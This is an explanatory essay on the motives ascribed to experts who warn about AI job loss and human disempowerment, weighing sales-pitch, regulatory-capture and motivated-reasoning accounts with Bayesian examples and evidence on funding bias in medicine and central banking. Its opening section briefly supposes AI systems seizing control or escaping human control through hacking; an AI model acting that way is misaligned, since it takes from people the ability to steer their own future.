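# Why experts warn of AI job loss and human disempowerment: motives, incentives and evidence

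## The warnings and the motives ascribed to those who give them

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that used to require a human mind, such as writing, programming and planning. Many AI developers and academic researchers expect AI to outdo humans at most of this work, and some, including the heads of companies that sell AI, warn that the result could be disastrous. Companies seldom say that their own products might kill people, so people also argue about whether these experts give warnings because the evidence supports them or because doing so brings them money, influence or standing, or advances a political goal.

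### Two warnings

A job-loss warning is a forecast that AI will remove a large share of paid work faster than new work appears. Human disempowerment means that people permanently lose the ability to steer their own future. It could happen suddenly, if AI systems seize control, or gradually, if people leave one decision after another to machines until their own wishes have little effect on what happens. Extinction is the extreme case, and researchers often group the two. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the essayist Scott Alexander (2026), quotes a survey question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

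Neither forecast implies the other. A perfectly obedient machine could take every job in a country, and a machine of little use in an office could still escape human control if it were good enough at, say, hacking. Plenty of people hold one without the other. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up, aim to automate the entire workforce within 30 years, according to the Economic Security Project's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025). One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, looks forward to this without fearing a takeover. He expects "radical abundance" and enough wealth to support the workers who lose their jobs.

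Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to the reverse. He has called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI is going, yet in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* he predicts economic growth of 3 to 5 percent from AI, where some enthusiasts predict 20 to 30. Slow growth can go with heavy layoffs, so his example shows only that someone can fear AI without expecting sudden economic change. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has both worries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems and "serious economic disruption" as separate risks.

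Some people reject both warnings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", argued in August 2025 that fears of job loss were overhyped and that humanity was still firmly in charge (Fortune, 2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a fuller case against expecting disempowerment, arguing that AI is a tool and that people can keep control of it without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

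### Who warns

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the danger of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", like reducing the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention jobs. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, the heads of three leading laboratories, among the signatories and noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* says the purpose was partly to let people who privately took the danger seriously see how many others did.

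Company heads have since gone further. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. Researchers inside the companies warn too, sometimes more bluntly than their employers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed with the warning and stayed in the job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

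Others who give these warnings draw no salary from an AI company. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, signed the 2023 statement and began campaigning the same year. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor who shared the prize, is a mixed case because he worked at Google until 2023, when he left, by his own account, to speak freely. Dan Hendrycks of the non-profit Center for AI Safety has compared the present moment to the conversations nuclear scientists had before the first atomic bomb.

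Most politicians came to the subject later, though Congressman Ted Lieu signed in 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes an American backlash that centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres until September 2026, when talk of extinction spread through Congress within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican best known on AI for wanting to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

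These groups have different stakes in whether people believe a forecast, including money, careers, standing and political goals. A company head may own shares worth billions, a non-profit depends on its donors, a senator wants votes, and a tenured professor mainly has a reputation to protect. A motive that fits one of them may fit the others badly.

### The rival explanations

The oldest complaint is that the warnings are a sales pitch, because a machine that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to be worth paying for. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported this suspicion on the day the statement appeared, citing the columnist Brian Merchant's earlier view that doomsaying "serves your marketing strategy" if you are Sam Altman. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026) makes the same charge in *Big AI Wants You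 to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, where the pitch is aimed at investors. Most versions concern extinction, but Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, extends the charge to jobs, counting forecasts of mass unemployment among the alarms that "showcase the supposed potency of AI". If anything, the pitch works better for jobs, since employers have an obvious reason to buy a product that replaces wages. Critics who make this charge often use the word "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a product's power.

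A different accusation is regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry gets rules written that serve it, often at the expense of rivals. According to this accusation, the warnings would frighten governments into adopting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Sacks is the most prominent person to make it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz raised it earlier, in 2023, recalling that Facebook and others had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it.

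Some critics say the warnings distract from AI's existing problems. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the 2023 statement "self-serving hype" that drew attention away from biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and AI's energy use. Philip Ball (2026) agrees in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. But warnings can distract people without anyone intending them to. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) argues that the fixation on doomsday has made things worse, but still thinks Coxon fairly described what people at the laboratories believe.

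Some explanations for the warnings are political. Basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test or work requirement, and a forecast that jobs will vanish is a strong argument for it. The New Republic pointed out in 2025 that Altman and Elon Musk both tie the end of ordinary employment to such payments. This doesn't establish whether the forecast or the policy came first. From the right, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, described an AI safety lobby that was traditionally allied with the left, angry at its loss of influence and trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

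Other critics look for motives in the warners' community. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, made what seems the better objection, which is that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs from AI, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Josh Marshall's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, in Talking Points Memo, observes that effective altruists and people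 with related ideas are everywhere among those building AI and those sounding the alarm. In that community, warning about AI could bring friends and status as well as grants.

Selection gets less attention as an explanation, perhaps because it implies no wrongdoing. The people who go to work on AI are those who think it will change everything, and reporters call the ones with striking numbers. Jones complains that journalists repeat round percentages and seldom ask where they came from.

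The last explanation is simply that the evidence persuaded them. Alexander defends it at length and calls the corporate-plot stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies worry just as much, that the company heads worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be bad business. Axios points out that laboratory staff see unreleased models weeks before the public does. This fits that explanation but doesn't rule out the community one, because the same employees talk to each other after work.

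### Sacks against Clark, October 2025

A speech turned the charge of regulatory capture into a public quarrel. On 13 October 2025 Clark (2025) published the speech, from a conference in Berkeley, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that this time the creatures are real. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He also said he was optimistic about how far the technology would go and about the chances of aligning it. He wanted the public to force companies like his own to publish more: economic data, monitoring of child safety and details of misaligned systems.

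A suspicious reader could find grounds for doubt in Clark's remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Clark also questioned others' motives, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was just a tool.

Sacks replied the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the background was probably SB 53, a new Californian law that sets transparency requirements for AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the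 only major AI company to back it publicly. Clark said Anthropic did so only because Congress was slow, and that a single federal standard would be better.

Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer to the claim that the law crushes small firms, but a weaker one to the broader suspicion, since a company can also gain from rules that burden its large rivals more than itself.

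Almost everyone in the quarrel had a stake in it. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it. Musk, who sided with Sacks, ran a competing laboratory.

The accusers also disagree with each other. Sacks described a calculated strategy in October 2025 and a donors' propaganda campaign in November, but by September 2026, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he was describing "panic", which suggests sincere fear. On the left, Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or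 not". Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but stresses that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The accusers' policy aims differ too, since Baker's institute wants regulators to do more about present harms and Sacks wants less regulation of nearly everything.

### Three ways a stake can act

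Much of this disagreement is about what the person giving the warning was thinking, and there are three possibilities to distinguish. For example, the head of an AI company might tell a newspaper that AI will do half of all office work within five years.

Suppose she privately expects a tenth but says half because a share sale is coming. That would be strategic exaggeration, which means claiming more than one believes in order to benefit.

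Suppose instead that she does believe it, but she came to believe it by reading every story about a firm that replaced its clerks and finding reasons to skip the stories in which the firm hired them back. This is motivated reasoning, in which a person searches for and weighs evidence unevenly, and sincerely reaches a conclusion partly because they want it to be true or useful.

Or suppose she weighed the evidence fairly and her honest estimate is half, while people who honestly estimated a tenth never founded AI companies, or left them, or don't get calls from newspapers. This would be a selection effect, in which a group's shared view arises from who joins, stays or gets heard, even if everyone reasons fairly.

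An expert's public warning would read the same whether she was exaggerating, her reasoning was motivated by her interests, or she belonged to a group that mostly attracts and keeps people who share her view. Her private messages would show whether she was exaggerating, but they wouldn't help with the other two explanations. If her reasoning is motivated, her estimate should shift when her interests change, even in private. Selection can be detected only by asking people who left the group or never joined it.

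All three can lead people to play a risk down as easily as up. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried. Alexander notes that LeCun also runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Any test that applies to Amodei also applies to LeCun and Sacks.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, and each answers a different question.

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
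|---|---|
| Theory of evidence and testimony | How much should a known motive lower one's trust in a forecast? |
| Bias measured in other fields | How far does a stake usually bend expert judgement? |
| Investment, legislation and news coverage | Do warnings in fact bring in money, favourable rules or cover? |
| Public and private statements over time | Do warners say the same thing in private, and do their forecasts move when their interests do? |
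| Costly actions | Do warners give up money or position, as people who believed the warning might? |
| Surveys | Do experts without a stake in AI companies give similar answers to those with one? |
| Interviews and self-reports | How did warners come to their view, and who joined or left their circles? |
| Political history | Did supporters of basic income adopt the forecast, or did forecasters adopt basic income? |
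| Forecasting records | Whose predictions came true? |

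## What a motive can and cannot show about a forecast

Several critics who call AI warnings a sales pitch also grant that the people giving them are sincere. Motivated reasoning, which psychologists have studied for decades, would explain how both could be true.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They feel objective throughout because they don't notice that wanting a different conclusion would have brought different facts to mind.

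Wanting a conclusion to be true can affect what people remember and which rules they use to reason about it. When researchers led students to think that introversion was desirable, the students recalled their own introverted behaviour more quickly, and students who were told the opposite did the reverse. When people estimate how likely it is that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, they usually ignore how many of the city's cabs are green. But when they were asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, they took that number into account and gave much lower estimates when it was low.

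The best-known example is uneven scrutiny. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Their complaints about the methods, such as small samples or missing controls, were reasonable, but each side was harder on the study it disagreed with. Both sides came away more convinced of their original views.

Kunda equally stressed the limits of motivated reasoning, writing that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". In the capital punishment experiment, people who had read one study, but not yet any criticism of it, moved towards its conclusion whatever they had thought beforehand.

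Ziva Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as mild. Other researchers found that smokers doubted a report on smoking, and that people who had just tested positive for a made-up enzyme deficiency thought it less serious than those who had tested negative. In each case, people played down a threat to themselves. This counts against the idea that AI developers have talked themselves into fear, since ordinary wishful thinking would lead them to play down the danger. The idea can still be right, but only if fear brings them something, such as money or a sense of importance, that outweighs the comfort of believing their work is harmless.

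*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviewed later research on Kunda's account and found the clearest support for one part of it, uneven scrutiny. Selective memory was a small and unreliable effect. People tend to seek out information they agree with, and even clinical psychologists do it when making a diagnosis, but the tendency varies a lot from study to study.

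According to the review, motivated reasoning is also more likely when evidence is ambiguous, and less likely when people will soon find out whether they are wrong. An amateur runner, for example, gains little from believing she is a champion if she has a race on Saturday. A forecast about AI in 2036 rests on ambiguous evidence and can't be checked soon, which leaves plenty of room for bias, both among people who expect catastrophe and among people who expect little to happen.

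Expertise may not protect people from motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which better reasoners were less biased and others in which they were only better at defending what they already thought. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased answer on political questions. But in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies the subject, points to evidence that experts sometimes judge research by whether it supports the conclusion they hoped for. He calls this humbling, though not for people who notice motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

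### Bulverism

Even if a critic could prove that Dario Amodei came to fear AI in this way, AI might still be dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at its content, is the genetic fallacy.

The writer C. S. Lewis coined the name Bulverism for the common mistake of explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that he is. In a 1941 passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis imagines a five-year-old called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father maintain, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he will never need to refute anybody: "Assume that your opponent is wrong, and explain his error".

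C.S. Lewis advised checking whether a claim is wrong before asking why someone believes it. If a man claims to have a large bank balance, it makes sense to ask about wishful thinking only after checking his arithmetic and finding a mistake. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) explains that Lewis also distinguished the causes of a belief from the reasons for it. True beliefs have causes too, so finding a cause doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

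Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the world to stop building AI smarter than people. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that knowing whether executives profit from talk of danger "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs" but not much about the danger itself. They say people have to look at the arguments about machines to learn about the danger.

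A forecaster's motive doesn't matter to anyone who can follow the arguments and check them. Readers can check Lewis's examples with a pencil, but forecasts about AI depend partly on unreleased models that only laboratory staff have seen, and partly on technical judgement that takes years to acquire. Most people can't check these forecasts, so they rely on the testimony of someone who ought to know, and the speaker's motive does matter to how far they should trust it. In the same way, a house-buyer who can't lift the floorboards is right to care that the surveyor is the seller's brother, because even if the house is sound, the brother's word isn't a good reason to think so.

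### How much a warning is worth

Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief given evidence, shows how much the motive matters. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a listener initially puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 10 percent, which is her prior probability. A disinterested expert would have an 80 percent chance of warning her if the danger were real and, because experts make mistakes, a 10 percent chance if it weren't. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would be dangerous and produce 80 warnings, while the other 900 would be safe and produce 90 false alarms. So 80 of the 170 warnings would be correct, and a listener who hears one should raise her estimate from 10 percent to about 47 percent.

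The likelihood ratio determines how much the warning should change the estimated odds of danger. It is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Here it is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8.

Now suppose the expert has something to gain from warning, so she would warn with probability 0.4 even if AI were safe. The 900 safe situations then produce 360 false alarms, and only 80 of the 440 warnings are correct. The ratio falls to 2, and the listener's estimate rises only to about 18 percent.

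| Expert | Chance of warning if there is danger | Chance of warning if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% |
| Gains by warning | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 18% |
| Warns whatever the facts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 69% |

If an expert would warn of danger whether or not it existed, the warning shouldn't change a listener's estimate of the risk. A motive can at most make a warning uninformative, which is different from making it evidence that AI is safe. To push the estimate below the initial 10 percent, a critic would have to show that experts are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. Some people do argue something like this when they say that anyone who really feared AI would stop building it. But that is a claim about how frightened people behave,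 and it needs its own evidence, which a list of someone's shareholdings doesn't provide.

It makes sense to do the opposite of what a speaker advises when the listener thinks the speaker is knowledgeable and has interests opposed to her own. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) takes this idea from the political scientists Lupia and McCubbins. It works for advice about what to do. For example, the founder of a small start-up who hears a large rival praise a new law could sensibly oppose the law for that reason alone, but she would have learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

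The last row of the table describes the opposite of the sales pitch, an expert who loses by warning. She will often keep quiet even when she is worried, but she will hardly ever warn without cause. Her warning is therefore stronger evidence than the disinterested expert's, provided that the loss is real. The loss is smaller than it seems when, for example, a researcher resigns in protest and then takes a better-paid job.

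The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If the disinterested expert looks into AI and does not warn, the listener's estimate should fall from 10 percent to about 2. If the expert who would lose by warning does not warn, it should fall only to about 6, because he would probably have stayed silent anyway. The listener should therefore discount Yann LeCun's reassurance about AI as long as LeCun runs an AI company, just as the listener should discount Amodei's warnings.

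The number of worried experts is also easy to misread. Two disinterested experts who reached the same worry independently would raise the listener's estimate from 10 percent to about 88. If the second got the idea from the first, or both got it from the same circle of friends, the second warning adds much less. A journalist who calls 100 disinterested experts will find about ten who are worried even if AI is perfectly safe, and ten is enough to fill an article. To learn anything from the article, a reader would need to know how many of the 100 were not worried.

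### Why bias is hard to tell from honest disagreement

The listener in the example knew how the expert's motive affected her judgement, but in real life this is hard to find out. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) observe that people in politics constantly accuse each other of motivated reasoning, but that it is much harder to prove, because it can be rational to discount information that is far from what one already believes. Anyone who sees a thermometer showing 30 degrees in Helsinki in January suspects the thermometer. So when a researcher who expects AI to transform the economy reads that it has barely helped some group of office workers, and starts looking for flaws in the study, she may be protecting her hopes or the value of her shares. Or she may have seen a good deal of contrary evidence and think the study is an outlier. The same is true of a sceptic who looks for flaws in an impressive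 demonstration.

Researchers call this the identification problem, because the same behaviour fits both bias and honest reasoning from a different starting point. Druckman and McGrath describe someone who doubts climate change, rejects a scientific report and accepts a newspaper article calling climate change a hoax. This looks like motivated reasoning, but he could reach the same belief if he only wanted the truth and trusted the newspaper more than the scientists.

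Many of the experiments change more than the reader's motive. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises the two usual designs for this. In the first, people read about a study whose methods stay the same while the experimenter changes whether its result suits their politics. In the second, the information stays the same while the experimenter changes which party endorses it. A reader in the first design may also have reason to think the unwelcome result is unlikely, and a reader in the second may have reason to distrust the people from the other party who endorse the information.

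The political scientist Andrew Little extended this point in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, using a mathematical model of people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. He showed that every such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone with no preferred conclusion but different starting beliefs, who would believe exactly the same things after seeing any evidence. In that model, no one can tell which of two camps is biased by watching how they react to the news. Little added that an innocent explanation that fits someone's behaviour doesn't show that the person had no motive.

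An experiment can avoid the problem by giving people a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. The economist Michael Thaler tried to do this in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave a figure that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. Each then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their figure. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one. Accurate estimates improved their odds of a $10 bonus.

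Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower than her first guess has no reason to think that either message is more truthful. In the terms of the earlier example, the likelihood ratio is 1. This holds whether she began by thinking that murder had risen or fallen sharply, so differences in starting beliefs don't affect the ratio.

Participants still trusted the pleasant message more. The 897 who preferred one party rated a message that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again with new participants a year later. People also trusted lies that reinforced their mistakes more than truths that corrected them, but only on topics where they wanted a particular answer to be true. Thaler concluded that the direction of a person's error is a clue to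 the direction of their motive. The clue isn't conclusive, because AI forecasters who always err in the same direction might share a motive or a bad model of how technology spreads.

Nine points is a moderate effect, and it comes from people with very little at stake. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that the design is also rather artificial, because people seldom get news in the form of being told their guess was too low. They tried a test with more natural information, based on the order in which people learn things. An unbiased person should reach the same view whatever the order, but someone who has already taken a side before learning the facts may interpret them to fit that side.

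In their first experiment, Little and Nunnari showed people arguments about real American ballot proposals and told them, before or after, which party's politicians supported each one. The order made no difference. In the second, they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. The gap was nearly 12 percent among those who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari think having to argue a case may distort judgement more than belonging to a party does, and that politicians and activists may therefore be more affected than voters.

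If that carries over to AI, the people to be most careful with would be those who have spent years arguing about it in public, on either side, such as Amodei, David Sacks, Yudkowsky and LeCun. A researcher who fills in an anonymous survey would be a safer guide. But ballot proposals are a very different subject from the end of the world, and nobody can randomly assign Anthropic shares to experts to see how their fears change. The nearest substitutes are to compare the same expert before and after her interests changed, and to compare experts who have a stake with equally knowledgeable people who don't.

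### Stories that work in reverse

Defenders of those who warn about AI often reply that the same motive could explain the opposite behavior. AI developers also have plenty to gain by denying risk, because customers prefer products that don't frighten them, legislators leave harmless industries alone, and staff like to feel that they are doing good. Some large technology firms do play down the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that even the laboratories known for their warnings do so routinely. If every AI company had kept quiet about extinction, critics could have blamed greed just as easily, and if greed explains warnings and silence equally well, neither is evidence of greed.

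This is a good reply to someone who says only that the companies profit from fear, but not to a critic who specifies who profits, from which audience, and when. If Anthropic warns to impress investors, its warnings should get louder before it raises money and softer in front of people who might hold it liable for harm. If it warns to burden its rivals, it should support rules that cost those rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Either prediction could prove false, and the critic couldn't then reverse the story without admitting that the first version had failed.

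The reply also doesn't show that the warnings can be taken at face value. Even if developers have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to deny it, the two don't cancel out. Suppose the listener in the example thinks the expert is equally likely to gain or lose by warning. Averaging those two rows of the table gives a 0.6 chance of a warning if there is danger and 0.21 if there isn't, so a warning raises the listener's estimate of danger to about 24 percent. That is a little more than the 18 percent for an expert who is known to gain, and about half the 47 percent for an expert with no stake. The estimate stays low because, if AI is safe, nearly all the warnings come from people who profit by them.

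### What each explanation predicts

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first, so the table below lists what to expect under each explanation. Forecast errors are hard to use as evidence when the forecast is of extinction, because no one would survive to confirm a correct one. Forecasts about jobs and AI capabilities are easier to check.

| Explanation | Public and private statements | Costly acts | Surveys | Forecast errors |
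|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic exaggeration, to sell products or win favourable rules | More alarm in public than in private; the message changes with the audience | Few real sacrifices | Anonymous answers are calmer than public statements | Public forecasts are too alarming; private ones do better |
| Deliberate distraction from present harms | Talk of future danger increases when present harms make news | Little effort or money goes to fixing present harms | Leaders who warn care less about present harms than their staff do | Public forecasts are too alarming |
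| Motivated reasoning by people who profit | Same view in private, but it shifts when their interests change | Some sacrifices, seldom of the main source of profit | People with a stake worry more than equally informed people without one | Errors fall mostly on the profitable side |
| Support for basic income | Support for the payments comes before the forecast | Warners spend money on the policy even when their business gains nothing | Supporters expect more job loss than equally informed opponents | Forecasts of job loss are too high; other AI forecasts show no such pattern |
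| Standing in a community | Views move towards the group's after people join | Sacrifices that the group admires, few that it dislikes | Worry depends more on membership than on expertise or employer | Members make the same mistakes together |
| Selection | Same view in private; the worry came before the job | Sincere sacrifices | People who left or never joined are calmer, and so are experts whom reporters don't quote | The best-known forecasts are more extreme than the average expert's |
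| Persuasion by the evidence | Same view to every audience; it moves in both directions as results come in | Sacrifices, including unpopular ones | Informed people without a stake worry about as much | Errors fall on both sides |
| An interest in playing the risk down | More worry in private than in public | People speak up mainly after they leave | People with a stake are calmer than equally informed people without one | Events outrun the forecasts |

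## How much interest bends expert judgement in other fields

The more a stake in the outcome biases experts' judgement, the more listeners should discount what those experts say. Researchers have tried to measure this bias in drug trials, monetary policy, immigration research and lawsuits.

### The size of the gap

Medicine has the longest record. Drug and medical device companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, so researchers can compare those trials with ones funded by others. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017, combined 75 papers that made this comparison. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

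Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach an overall conclusion in its favour. So if 60 of every 100 other trials reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 company-sponsored trials would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They also couldn't estimate how much larger the benefits looked in company-sponsored trials, because the papers that measured this reported it in too many different ways.

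Some studies find no gap, but they may be too small to detect one. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* looked at 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or the nutrients that feed them, and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Yet 32 of the 40 company-funded trials reached a positive conclusion, against 7 of the 11 that declared other funding. The company-funded rate was about 1.26 times the other, a ratio close to Cochrane's, but 11 trials are too few to distinguish the difference from chance. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies, of which five found a link and six didn't.

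The choice of statistic can also make the gap sound bigger than it is. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 percent of trials that companies funded alone favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of trials that they funded with others. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9 between the two groups.

Central banks also evaluate their own policies. In quantitative easing (QE), a central bank buys large amounts of government bonds and other assets to stimulate the economy. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies of its effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area. On average, they found a peak increase in output of 1.57 percent. Papers written entirely by central bankers found an increase about 0.72 percentage points larger than papers written entirely by academics, after adjusting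 for the country and for the number and experience of the authors. Every central bank paper reported a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did.

A few very large estimates account for much of this gap. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reran the analysis with methods that give outliers less weight, and in most versions the gap was no longer significant. For purchases worth 1 percent of GDP, it shrank from 0.15 percentage points to 0.04 with one method and to zero with another. They did confirm that central bankers described their results in more positive language. Weale and Wieladek have a stake too, which they disclose, because they used to work at the Bank of England and their own papers are in the sample.

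Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023), in a second *Fifty shades of QE*, replied that nobody studying earthquakes would give less weight to the big ones. Central bankers, including Ben Bernanke when he chaired the US Federal Reserve, had cited several of the largest estimates in speeches. In the new analysis, central bankers' estimates were higher than academics' all along the range, by 0.77 points near the bottom and 1.87 near the top, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. The typical central banker is probably at most a little more optimistic than the typical academic, but the most optimistic estimates probably come from central banks. Newspaper readers would mainly hear about those estimates, and the same may be true of AI forecasts.

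### Whether the stake is the cause

Experts with a stake in a question can disagree with those without one even when the stake hasn't changed anyone's judgement. Drug companies may pay mainly for trials they expect to win. Economists who believe in government action may go to work for central banks while doubters stay at universities. Fabo and colleagues offer this selection effect as the "more benign explanation" of their results.

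They also looked for signs of pressure at work, and found that central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output went on to have better careers. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about half a rank, where one rank is the difference between economist and senior economist. But this result comes from only 27 people, and it was no longer statistically significant when the sample included researchers whose jobs hadn't changed.

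The leaders of Germany's Bundesbank publicly opposed QE, and its researchers estimated the effect on output at 0.88 percentage points below the academics' average. This would fit staff leaning towards their bosses' views, although only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect. But central bankers were no more optimistic about their own bank's QE than about QE elsewhere. That finding fits a shared professional outlook better than loyalty to an employer, though few papers allowed the comparison.

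Bargaining experiments can rule out selection because the researchers assign the interests at random. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students play the two sides of a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages and guessed how much a judge had awarded the plaintiff, with a reward for accuracy. Without further instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more on average than defendants did, and the actual award was $30,560. In earlier experiments of this kind, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'.

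So a stake people didn't choose can bias their judgement even when they are rewarded for accuracy. The main weakness is that this evidence comes from students considering a single case in a classroom. But *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes the same kind of bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

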